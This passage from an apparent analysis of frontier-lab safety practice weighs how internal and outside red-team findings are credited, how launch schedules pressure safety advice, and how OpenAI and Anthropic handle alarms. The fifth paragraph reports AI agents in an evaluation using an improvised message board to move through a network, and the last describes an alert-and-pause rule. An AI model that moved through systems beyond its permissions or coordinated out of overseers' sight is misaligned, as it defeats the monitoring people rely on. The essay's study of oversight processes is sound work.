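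If companies hide most of their own findings, the published outside findings may look more important than they were. Suppose a company fixes 40 problems before a launch, 30 found by staff and ten by outsiders. If it publishes all ten outside findings and only two of its own, a reader will think outsiders found ten of 12 problems rather than ten of 40. Something like this may have happened with the reports from UK AISI and US CAISI. Both companies described those reports at some length, whereas the jailbreaks that OpenAI found in Astra got a sentence or two.

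Published accounts can also understate outsiders' contribution, because outsiders may need the company's permission to publish and a company that wants to look competent has reason to credit its own staff. Counting fixes also doesn't show which ones mattered. One outside red teamer who says that a model is unlike any earlier one may influence a launch more than 20 small repairs to a classifier. The available evidence shows that outsiders' findings led to real changes, but it isn't enough to estimate what share of the changes they caused.

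Staff findings may also have no effect if managers want to launch on time. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision under the oversight of a board committee. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the company had shortened its safety testing, which suggests that schedules can put pressure on this process. If leaders rejected a biologist's advice, a system card would probably not mention it.

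With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders accepted delays after a warning from their own staff. OpenAI described the new security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish Astra's original planned release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The company had also just suffered an embarrassing break-in, which may have made its leaders more willing to wait than usual.

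An early warning can also fail without any manager overruling it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. They misjudged the activity despite having the access and early start that outside partners ask for.

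For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's system now pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Similarly, Anthropic's policy on Opus 4 applied the stronger protections until someone could show that they were unnecessary. Under such a rule, an expert can justify more caution by pointing out that nobody has yet shown the model to be safe enough, without proving that it is dangerous. But OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers models that misbehave, and a virologist worried about a checkpoint's answers has no equivalent alarm. A company's leaders can also change the rules, as Anthropic has done since Opus 4 and OpenAI is doing now.
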